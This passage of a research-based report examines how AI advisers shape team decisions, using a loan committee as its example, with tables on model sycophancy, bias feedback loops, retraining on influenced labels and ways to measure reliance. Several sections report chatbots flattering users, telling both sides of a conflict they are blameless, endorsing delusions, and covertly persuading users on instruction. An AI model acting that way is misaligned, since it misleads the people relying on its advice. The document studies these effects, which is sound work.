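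In the tax task, the chatbot could work out the answer. It had much less opportunity to help in the rule-discovery task, where it could only choose informative examples, which it did badly by default. A loan decision has elements of both tasks. The adviser can calculate whether the restaurant's income covers the repayments, and a member would do well to ask for that. But if the member asks whether the restaurant has a good location, the adviser has to select from many true points, and the member's enthusiasm may influence which ones it selects.

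### How sycophantic current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend in this imbalance since 2024.

Other measures do show changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites SpiralBench, a test in which one model plays a vulnerable user for 20 turns. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on this test. A model may have learned to stop praising a user's grand theory but still list mostly favourable arguments about an investment. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared several aspects of sycophancy, the share of supportive arguments best predicted people's final choices, and flattery predicted them least. A committee should therefore worry more about one-sided lists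 of arguments than about compliments.

The way people reach a model matters too. Most researchers use a programming interface designed for developers, while most of the public uses an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models both ways. They used accounts of personal conflicts from an online forum, and checked whether replies validated the writer, softened criticism, accepted the writer's framing, or took the side of whoever was asking. The table pools the four measures:

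| Model | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These figures include some ordinary politeness, such as softening criticism, which can be kind without being misleading. Siding with whoever describes the conflict is a clearer failure. Klem and Peters tested for this by describing each conflict once from each party's point of view and counting how often the model told both that they were not at fault. DeepSeek told both parties this in 82% of conflicts through the developer interface and 43% in the app. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher in the app than through the developer interface. A bank that relied on published tests could therefore misjudge the product its staff use.

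### Stored conversations and user profiles

Many AI products now keep earlier conversations or a short profile of the user. To see how this affects sycophancy, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models these conversations, or profiles distilled from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong.

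| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with user profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A profile of a few lines often had more effect than the two weeks of conversation it summarised. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain much of the difference. Text unrelated to the user also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggested that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

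Jain and colleagues separately tested whether two of the models slanted explanations of political issues towards the user's views. Chat history had this effect only when the model could accurately infer those views from it. The loan committee's adviser might become more agreeable after any long conversation, but it could favour restaurants to suit a particular member only if it had learned that the member likes them.

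All five models date from 2025, and companies may build their profiles differently than the researchers did. The results also depend on the kind of sycophancy tested. Context did not affect GPT-5.1 here, but a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave examples that unhelpfully confirmed people's guesses in Batista and Griffiths' puzzle.

Records of real conversations suggest that users and chatbots influence each other over longer periods. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a model in which each influenced the other fitted chat logs containing delusions significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages and the users in 15% of theirs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots attributed grand significance to the user's ideas or actions in 37.5% of their messages. These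 logs come from conversations that went badly wrong, so they can show what a spiral looks like but not how common spirals are.

### Four members with four assistants

All of this evidence is about individuals. There appear to be no experiments that give every member of a team an agreeable private assistant and then check whether the team decides correctly, so the claims about teams that follow are inferences.

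Suppose four committee members are each 60% confident that the restaurant will repay, each for a separate weak reason. Together, the four reasons multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, which makes repayment 84% likely. Before the meeting, each member discusses the application with a private assistant and receives 11 net confirmations that contain no real information, so each arrives 99% sure. If the members treated one another's confidence as independent evidence, they would put the chance of a mistake at less than one in 200 million. If they had all formed their first impression from the same AI-written summary, the evidence would justify only 60% confidence.

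If two members had leaned the other way, the same process would produce two people certain that the restaurant will repay and two certain that it won't. Each side would have a well-argued list, but neither list would help settle the question. The disagreement would at least be visible, whereas a shared conviction would give the team no sign of a problem.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that agreement is the more likely outcome with a typical assistant, because people with opposite leanings moved closer together and became more confident. This helps when the assistant is right, but when it is wrong, members who would have disagreed may now share its mistake, even though they never discussed the loan with each other.

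The closest experiment on groups used a neutral assistant rather than an agreeable one. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 391 online groups of three that discussed American policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Before the discussion, each member of some groups spent seven minutes with an AI that asked questions and avoided taking sides. Members of other groups wrote down their thoughts alone or watched an unrelated video.

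Thirty per cent of the people who talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy before the group met, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. Their groups then scored higher on a standard measure of discussion quality, which covers how well people justify their views and respect other people's. The gap between the most extreme members also shrank more during the discussion, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. The questions had no right answers, so nobody can say whether the groups became wiser or only more alike. But preparing privately with an AI can clearly affect a later meeting, and the effect need not be harmful if the AI asks questions instead of supporting the person's existing view.

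An agreeable assistant might make members more polite rather than more stubborn. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss economic growth and the environment with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Participants then discussed the same topic with a person whom the researchers had told to disagree with them and gradually move towards consensus. People whose chatbot had always supported them expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with that person, compared with 39% after a balanced chatbot and 31% after one that always disagreed. Committee members could therefore arrive with inflated confidence and still object less. The experiment did not test that combination, because every conversation had to end in agreement.

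Teams may also prefer the assistants that help them least. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared three-member groups with and without AI members. On a creative task, groups of two people and one supportive AI scored well above all-human groups for the quality of their discussion, while groups with a contrarian AI scored well below them. Support may be what a group needs in creative work. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a drawback in its title, and that effect could lead members to consult their assistants more and their colleagues less.

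When team members use private assistants, the team also needs to record initial judgements earlier. If members write down their answers just before the meeting, all four will already be 99% sure, and a reviewer will mistake their answers for four strong and separate opinions. To show how much of that certainty came from talking to the assistant, members would have to record their answers and confidence before opening it and again afterwards.

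## How judgements and standards drift over weeks and months

If members record their answers before opening an assistant, that day's conversation can't influence them, but earlier conversations still can. A member who has read 600 AI-written summaries in a year may have come to judge accounts as the assistant does. Her initial judgement on the next file would then include the assistant's bias.

The people, the AI system and the records both rely on can all change slowly. Members can pick up the adviser's habits or lose practice at reading accounts. A developer can retrain the AI system on decisions it influenced. Staff and AI systems can copy a guess from one document to the next until nobody remembers it was a guess.

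### How people learn an adviser's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

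The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. On new groups of faces, the program chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The program could do the task well when trained on the correct answers, with 96% accuracy and almost no bias, but the human answers were right only 63% of the time. A program that can't predict individual answers can still improve its score by choosing the more common one more often. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time.

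A loan committee's decisions on borderline files are probably noisy too. An adviser trained on them could turn the members' slight lean towards approval into a strong one.

Next, 50 new people did the task alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged another 300 groups of faces, and saw the program's answer to each group only after giving their own. Their answers shifted from 51% "more sad" in the first 50 trials to 61% in the last 50. They could not have been copying the program's answers, so they must have learned the bias from earlier trials.

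Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the program. A second group of 50 saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces, choosing "more sad" 55% of the time. Another 50 people then saw the second group's answers. The researchers also ran two versions in which they misled participants about where the answers came from:

| Actual source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first 50 trials | "More sad" in last 50 trials |
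|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No significant change | No significant change |

The AI system therefore had more influence partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people believed they came from an AI. The comparison doesn't show that people would resist a strongly biased colleague, since the human answers contained much less bias to learn. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their experiment ran the feedback loop only once, and nobody retrained the AI system on the last group's answers.

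In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points on average shifted people's own estimates by about 2 points over 30 trials. In a follow-up with 50 people and five rounds of trials, the average shift was 5 points, and it grew by about a point per round.

An accurate algorithm improved people's judgement by the same process, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points in the main experiment and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence. Asking committee members whether the adviser has changed their judgement would therefore be a poor way to detect drift.

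Social judgements can move in either direction as well. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to match photographs of strangers, first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that contradicted stereotypes reversed people's original bias, though this influence spread less readily. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so the experiments show that advice can shift judgements quickly, but not whether the shift lasts. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the bias they observed would last.

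### Whether unaided skill declines

A committee member who always starts from the summary gets less practice at finding problems in the accounts. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors can use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several centres began using it routinely. According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The margin of error for this fall of 6 percentage points ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

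Other changes could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the task when a tool reliably does one part. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

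A larger trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. This table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
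| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among less experienced doctors while they were using AI. The trial could still have missed a moderate loss of skill, because its margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured skill at different times. Budzyń and colleagues looked at unaided examinations while the same doctors were using AI for other examinations, whereas the Norwegian trial looked at examinations after the doctors had lost access to the AI. People may search less carefully while they have a tool and recover once they lose it. If so, the Norwegian result gives little reassurance about a loan committee that never stops using its AI adviser.

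A team may still do better overall with a tool that weakens its unaided skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The lost skill matters most when someone has to notice that the AI system has failed. On the loan committee, someone would have to read the bakery's accounts well enough to tell a grant from a sale.

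### When an adviser learns from decisions it influenced

Developers train many AI systems on examples with recorded answers, called labels. A bank might use the committee's decisions as labels, because it never learns whether most rejected applicants would have repaid. But those decisions already reflect the adviser's recommendations.

Consider only sound applications, which are those the borrower would repay. Suppose the first adviser wrongly recommends declining 10% of them. The committee follows some of these wrong recommendations, and it also declines 5% of the sound applications that the adviser supported. If each retrained adviser exactly reproduces the committee's latest pattern of decisions, its error rate is

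new rate = share followed × old rate + 5% × (1 − old rate)

If the committee follows nine out of ten wrong recommendations, the first retraining raises the error rate to 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 13.5%. The outcome after further retraining depends heavily on how often members overrule the adviser:

| Wrong recommendations followed | First adviser | After one retraining | After five | Eventually |
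|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Nine in ten | 10% | 13.5% | 23.0% | 33.3% |
| All | 10% | 14.5% | 30.4% | 100% |

Chiang and colleagues found that groups followed wrong advice 68% of the time. At that rate, the error rate would settle at 13.5%. In all these cases, a committee that wrongly declined 5% of sound applications on its own would make fewer mistakes of this kind without the adviser.

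A test that compared each new adviser with the lending committee's past decisions would always show perfect agreement. Repayment records would eventually reveal wrong approvals, but not wrong refusals, because declined applicants have no repayment records.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this process with about 31,000 hospital records. Their model predicted whether an intensive-care patient would die within 48 hours. A false prediction of death could lead doctors to stop active treatment, and if the patient then died, the record would make the prediction look correct. The researchers updated the model year by year, mostly assuming the worst case, in which every false alarm became a recorded death. The model's real performance deteriorated, but a model updated this way can appear stable or even improved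 when tested against the corrupted records.

Human correction helped more than one might expect. A model that began with a 20% false-alarm rate but had half its false alarms corrected deteriorated considerably less than an uncorrected model that began at 10%. Adam and colleagues also warn that hospitals can't detect the problem with a silent trial, in which clinicians never see the model's predictions, because those predictions can't influence treatment.

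Correct predictions can also make records misleading. If a warning leads doctors to save a patient, the record shows a warning followed by no death, which looks like a false alarm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analysed how a new risk score can be inaccurate when it replaces one that already guides people's actions.

Evidence from a hospital suggests that each update may make a model only slightly worse. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They asked clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. A standard measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk fell by less than 2% with each retraining, but the losses added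 up. Retraining seemed to do less harm when it left out patients whose outcomes an alert might have changed.

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) recommends that decisions people may get wrong be confirmed by outside experts, or checked against later outcomes, before they are used as labels. A bank that uses a language model as an adviser and never retrains it could still create a similar loop by giving it past decisions as precedents.

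### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to everyone who uses a language model. People's opinions shape the model's training, the model's replies influence people, and their later messages shape the next version. The hypothesis is that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

In one mathematical model, a group of people each make repeated, imperfect measurements of some quantity. They also hear an AI system's estimate, which it builds partly from their own estimates. Each person treats the AI's estimate as independent and so counts their own earlier views again.

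Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. In a group of n people, one person's evidence passes through the AI and returns to the group with a total weight of n × λ₁ × λ₂. If this total is 1 or less, the group eventually settles on the truth. If it is above 1, the group never does, because old evidence multiplies faster than new measurements can correct it.

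For a committee of four, the threshold is a weight of one half in each direction, since 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. For 100 people, it is one tenth. But the model assumes that people never realise their own views are coming back to them. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking could counteract the loop, as could abilities that AI systems gain from sources other than people. They also expect people to place less trust in each opinion as a group grows.

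Their other evidence is mixed. In a simulation, 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarised their own opinions, and the agents converged near one extreme on all four topics. The group included no people, and the agents were told how far to trust the authority.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. The range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages narrowed over time with GPT-4 but widened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It tended to narrow after the site switched to a new version of a model. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant. The researchers do not know why variety dropped. People's ideas can narrow without becoming false, so these conversations can't show that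 anyone became locked into an error.

### How an assumption becomes a fact in the records

Suppose a café leaves its rent out of a loan application. The AI adviser writes in its summary, "Rent assumed to be £24,000, typical for the area." The minutes list only "Rent £24,000". A colleague copies the figure into the café's annual review. When the café applies for a second loan, the adviser searches the bank's files and reports that three documents support the figure.

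Each later document accurately copies the one before it. Someone comparing the annual review with the minutes would find no mistake, and would have to go back to the original summary to discover that nobody had ever seen a lease.

A warning that a figure is "assumed" can disappear even if most people who copy the figure are careful. If each person has an 80% chance of keeping the word, it will survive five successive copies only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Once the word is gone, the next reader has less reason to check the figure.

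Repeating the figure also makes it look better supported, although three copies of a guess provide no more evidence than the original. The guess may have been rough, but readers can't tell that from the later documents.

The invented contact list in the AI Village spread in much this way, but one case can't show how often assumptions come to be treated as facts in ordinary offices. The hospital simulation by Adam and colleagues involved a similar error with numerical data: a false prediction was recorded as an outcome, and the next model was trained on it as if it were true.

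### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The strongest evidence against rapid drift comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the researchers instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks later, these users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a small change compared with how much people's views normally vary.

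Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. That conversation moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as in the first group. It changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 1 point in the first group. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

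The effect of covert persuasion also did not clearly grow from week to week. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the topic received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, but their views did not shift any more. Both findings are evidence against the idea that small influences necessarily accumulate.

However, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. A loan committee, by contrast, would read about 100 recommendations in eight weeks, all about decisions it has to make.

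A smaller test in the same project came closer to this situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or quietly favourable to it. The favourable version shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. However, the test measured opinions rather than accuracy.

### From the laboratory to a working team

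All the experiments on people described here measured individuals, so applying their results to teams is an inference. The experiments on faces and dots asked for quick judgements about unfamiliar images, and participants had little besides the AI's answers to learn from. A working team has written rules, colleagues, time to check and, eventually, some outcomes. These should limit drift, particularly for standards that members can check by calculation. If the committee's rules require income of 1.50 times the repayments, anyone can work out whether a loan meets that standard.

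The estimate of future income used in the calculation is easier to shift. In the dot experiments, people's own estimates moved by roughly 8% to 20% of the algorithm's bias. If the same proportions held for loans, an adviser that overstated incomes by 10% would lead members to overstate them by about 1% to 2% when working alone. A 2% overstatement would make a true ratio of 1.47 look like 1.50. An error of that size matches the committee's slip in February, but the slide to 1.14 by the following January would require the shift to continue every month.

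Evidence that bias keeps growing is much weaker than evidence for the initial shift. Glickman and Sharot saw bias increase over several rounds of trials, but Velez and colleagues found no clear increase over weeks. Bias could keep growing if each retraining gives team members a more biased adviser, or if each decision sets a slightly more lenient precedent. Accurate advice should reduce bias, as it did in the dot experiments.

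If only one member drifted, that member would begin to disagree with the others more often. A shared adviser can move all four in the same direction without much changing how often they disagree. They could then approve loans they would once have refused, while their votes looked just as independent as before.

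## What records and test cases reveal about independence

Minutes that list only final votes look the same whether four members judged a file separately, copied one adviser or drifted together for a year. To tell these apart, a team needs to record five things for each decision:

- each member's initial judgement, including confidence
- the AI adviser's recommendation, and what members had already told the adviser
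- each member's final answer and confidence
- the outcome, once anyone learns it
- the original source of each fact that affected the decision

Most of what follows depends on the person's initial judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance on the AI from a case where the person's initial answer already matched the AI's. For example, a member who would have approved a loan anyway casts the same vote as one who copied the AI.

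### Ten files

The table below is an invented record of ten loan files. Each file has four letters, one per member, always in the same order. R marks a right answer and W a wrong one. In this example, the bank eventually learned the right answer to every file.

| File | AI advice | Initial answers | Average confidence | Final answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R R R R | 85% | R R R R | 95% |
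| 2 | R | R R R R | 80% | R R R R | 95% |
| 3 | R | R R R R | 80% | R R R R | 95% |
| 4 | R | R R W R | 75% | R R R R | 90% |
| 5 | R | R W R R | 75% | R R R R | 90% |
| 6 | R | W R R W | 60% | R R R R | 85% |
| 7 | R | R R R W | 70% | R R R W | 80% |
| 8 | W | R W R R | 70% | R W W R | 70% |
| 9 | W | W W W R | 65% | W W W W | 90% |
| 10 | W | W R W W | 60% | W W W W | 90% |

Each member was initially right on seven files, and so was the AI adviser. The members' final answers were right 72.5% of the time, up from 70% at the start. Majority verdicts were right on seven files, wrong on two and tied on one, for both the initial and final answers. But the number of unanimous files rose from three to eight, and two of those eight verdicts were wrong.

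Initial judgements also show how much better the members could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best results possible from combining their own predictions with the AI's. If these members had always known whether to believe themselves or the adviser, they would have been right 82.5% of the time.

**Reliance.** Members and the adviser initially gave different answers ten times. Tsuchiya and Baba used four measures that apply to such disagreements:

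| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 7 of 10 disagreements | 70% |
| Rightly switched | 4 of the 5 times the AI was right | 80% |
| Rightly held firm | 2 of the 5 times the member was right | 40% |
| Right after a disagreement | 6 of 10 disagreements | 60% |

A team needs to measure both how often people switch to the AI's answer when they should and how often they keep their own answer when they should. Someone who always copied the AI would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never changed an answer would score the reverse. With a single AI adviser, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants scored 59% and 49% when predicting incomes, and 36% and 73% when predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

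Counting how often people agree with the AI is less useful. In the table, 37 of the 40 final answers match the adviser's, but 30 of those matched from the start.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. The calculation above counts three harmful switches, in which a member gave up a right answer for the adviser's wrong one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a traditional definition that also includes people who started with a wrong answer and kept it after wrong advice. This definition would add seven answers from files 8, 9 and 10, although those members might have made the same mistakes without the adviser.

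Researchers developed these measures for individuals, but in a team, a member may switch answers because of colleagues rather than the AI. On file 8, the third member abandoned a right answer that two colleagues shared, so the AI is the more likely cause. On files 9 and 10, both the AI and three colleagues disagreed with the member who was right. To separate the two influences, members would have to record another answer after reading the AI's advice but before the meeting.

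**Shared errors.** The first and third members were both initially wrong on files 9 and 10. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 of files, or 0.9 out of ten. The correlation between two members' errors is

(share both wrong − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. Here it is (0.2 − 0.09) / 0.21 = 0.52. One fewer shared mistake, with the same error rates, would have reduced it to 0.05, so a correlation from ten files is very uncertain.

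The average correlation across all six pairs of members was 0.13 for initial answers and 0.72 for final ones. According to the formula for averaged estimates, which is only a rough guide for votes, the team went from the equivalent of 2.9 independent opinions to 1.3.

The members' initial confidence averaged 72%, 2 points above their initial accuracy. Their final confidence averaged 88%, 15.5 points above their final accuracy, and they were 90% confident on both files that they unanimously got wrong. If a team doesn't record confidence on every file, it can ask members to estimate how many files they got right and subtract the actual number. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses this measure. A member who got seven files right but estimated nine would score +2.

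**Disagreement.** Four independent members who are each right 70% of the time should disagree on 7.5 files out of ten. These members initially disagreed on seven. After their final answers, the first member was right on eight files and the others on seven each, so the expected figure was

10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7³ − 0.2 × 0.3³) = 7.2

They disagreed on only two, which is a dissent deficit of about five files before any allowance for easy cases.

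### Allowing for easy files

Easy cases can create the appearance of a large dissent deficit. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, 14 independent advisers are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% on the rest. Each side gets at least two votes on 73% of questions. Using only the advisers' average accuracy of 70%, one would expect 95% and wrongly infer a deficit of 22 percentage points.

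The remedy is to sort cases by difficulty, calculate the expected disagreement within each group and then combine the results. The sorting must not depend on how members voted, because files on which everyone copied the adviser would then count as easy. A lender could instead sort files by how far the applicant's income exceeds the required 1.50 times the repayments.

Suppose that this test had classed files 1 to 5 as clear and 6 to 10 as borderline. All the final answers on the clear files were right, so the expected disagreement there is zero. On the borderline files, the first member was right 60% of the time and the others 40%, which gives

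5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.4³ − 0.4 × 0.6³) = 4.4

The deficit shrinks from about 5.2 files to 2.4. Even this adjustment may remove too much, because the members agreed on files 4 and 5 only after one of them switched to the adviser's answer.

Disagreement fell from seven files to two between the initial and final answers. The difficulty of the files can't explain the change, because both sets of answers cover the same files. Good arguments could explain some of it, so the team also needs to know which answers were correct. Members converged on the right answer for files 4, 5 and 6, and on the wrong one for files 9 and 10.

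### Tracing facts to their sources

The team has to record who supplied each important fact, which document it came from and whether anyone checked it, because votes cannshow whether members relied on the same evidence. A reviewer can then trace each fact back and count its original sources instead of the documents that repeat it.

A reviewer who traced the café's rent back to its source would find only the AI-written summary, with no lease behind it. For the bakery, the reviewer would reach a page of accounts and could find the grant there.

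The restaurant case is harder because each of the adviser's four reasons might come from a real document. A reviewer would also need the member's messages to the adviser, to see that the member stated an opinion before the adviser gave its reasons.

No experiment described here tested whether this kind of tracing improves a team's decisions, but professionals seem to need help with overlapping evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists treated their own information and an AI's prediction as independent, even though both can depend on the same scan. The radiologists also gave the AI's prediction too little weight. On average, the prediction did not improve their performance, but information that the AI lacked did.

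### Cases with known answers

The loan committee could avoid waiting a year for outcomes by mixing in files whose outcomes someone else already knows, such as old loans from another branch with the names changed.

Airports do something similar. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and records whether the security officer notices it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at one European airport, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real items through. Officers who did better on the projected images were more likely to find the real items.

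The scores still overstated how well officers found real items. Officers detected 79% of those, and a higher share of the projected images. Comparing groups reliably took about 100 images per officer, and judging an individual took more. If a committee that decides 50 files a month were tested at the airport's rate, about one test for every 34 bags, it would need more than five years to reach 100 tests.

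Hidden tests can reveal mistakes that an announced test would not. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in what they knew was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six readers in the study session.

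Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the rarity of cancer, which was present in about 1% of the mammograms during normal work and half of those in the study session. The setting also differed, so rarity may not explain all of it. Either way, a committee that did well on a training day could still miss bad loans in its regular work.

Including cases without cancer was important, because a radiologist who flagged every mammogram would have found every cancer. The airport's data recorded only whether officers noticed threats, so Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A loan committee would likewise need test files it should approve as well as files it should decline.

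Both studies measured individuals but did not test whether colleagues made the same mistakes. Testing that would require all four committee members to judge each test file separately, before any discussion.

A team can also test whether members notice bad advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises in which people receive AI advice that contains deliberate mistakes. For its drill, the committee might pair a bakery's real accounts with an AI summary that counts a grant as sales. If all four members missed the mistake, they were probably relying on the summary. If one member noted the mistake in an initial judgement but later voted to approve, a correct objection was dropped during the discussion.

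The best files for such a drill are ones that members can judge correctly without help. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments in which nurses consistently misclassified routine cases when given misleading AI predictions, and did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. Nurses without AI handled the same cases easily. This evidence is about individuals rather than teams, and Hunter and colleagues' drills are an untested proposal.

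### Withholding advice at random

A bank could also hide the AI's advice on a random selection of real applications. If members disagreed on 45% of files without advice and 20% with it, the lower disagreement would probably not be because those files were easier, since random selection gives both groups a similar mix. The bank could make this comparison without knowing any loan outcomes.

Random selection also helps when the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes it for bail decisions, where some outcomes are also missing. Judges would receive AI recommendations on randomly chosen cases, and researchers would compare decisions made with and without the recommendations.

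To see why this works for loans, suppose the bank randomly divides 200 applications into two equal groups:

| Group of 100 | Approved | Repaid | Not repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| With AI advice | 60 | 54 | 6 |

With advice, the committee made three fewer bad loans and approved three more applicants who repaid. Both groups should contain about the same number of sound applicants, so the committee must have wrongly rejected about three fewer of them with advice. The bank can estimate this difference without knowing how many sound applicants it rejected in either group, though chance could easily produce a gap of three in groups this small.

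Randomising advice is practical with professionals. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of them AI recommendations of deliberately varied quality. The paper's theoretical model predicts that people make less effort as an AI system improves. If so, committee members who saw that the advice was missing might read the accounts unusually carefully. Their performance would then show what they can do without the adviser, but not how carefully they check its advice on a normal day.

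Withholding advice can also lead to worse decisions if the adviser is good. The bank could reduce this harm by showing the committee the advice after it has voted but before the applicant hears the result, and recording the committee's decisions before and after it sees the advice.

### Deciding the same case twice

When someone decides a case again without seeing the first decision, a disagreement can reveal a possible mistake long before the outcome does. Breast-screening services offer the most evidence, because two people often read each mammogram. In some centres the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, and in others the software hides it.

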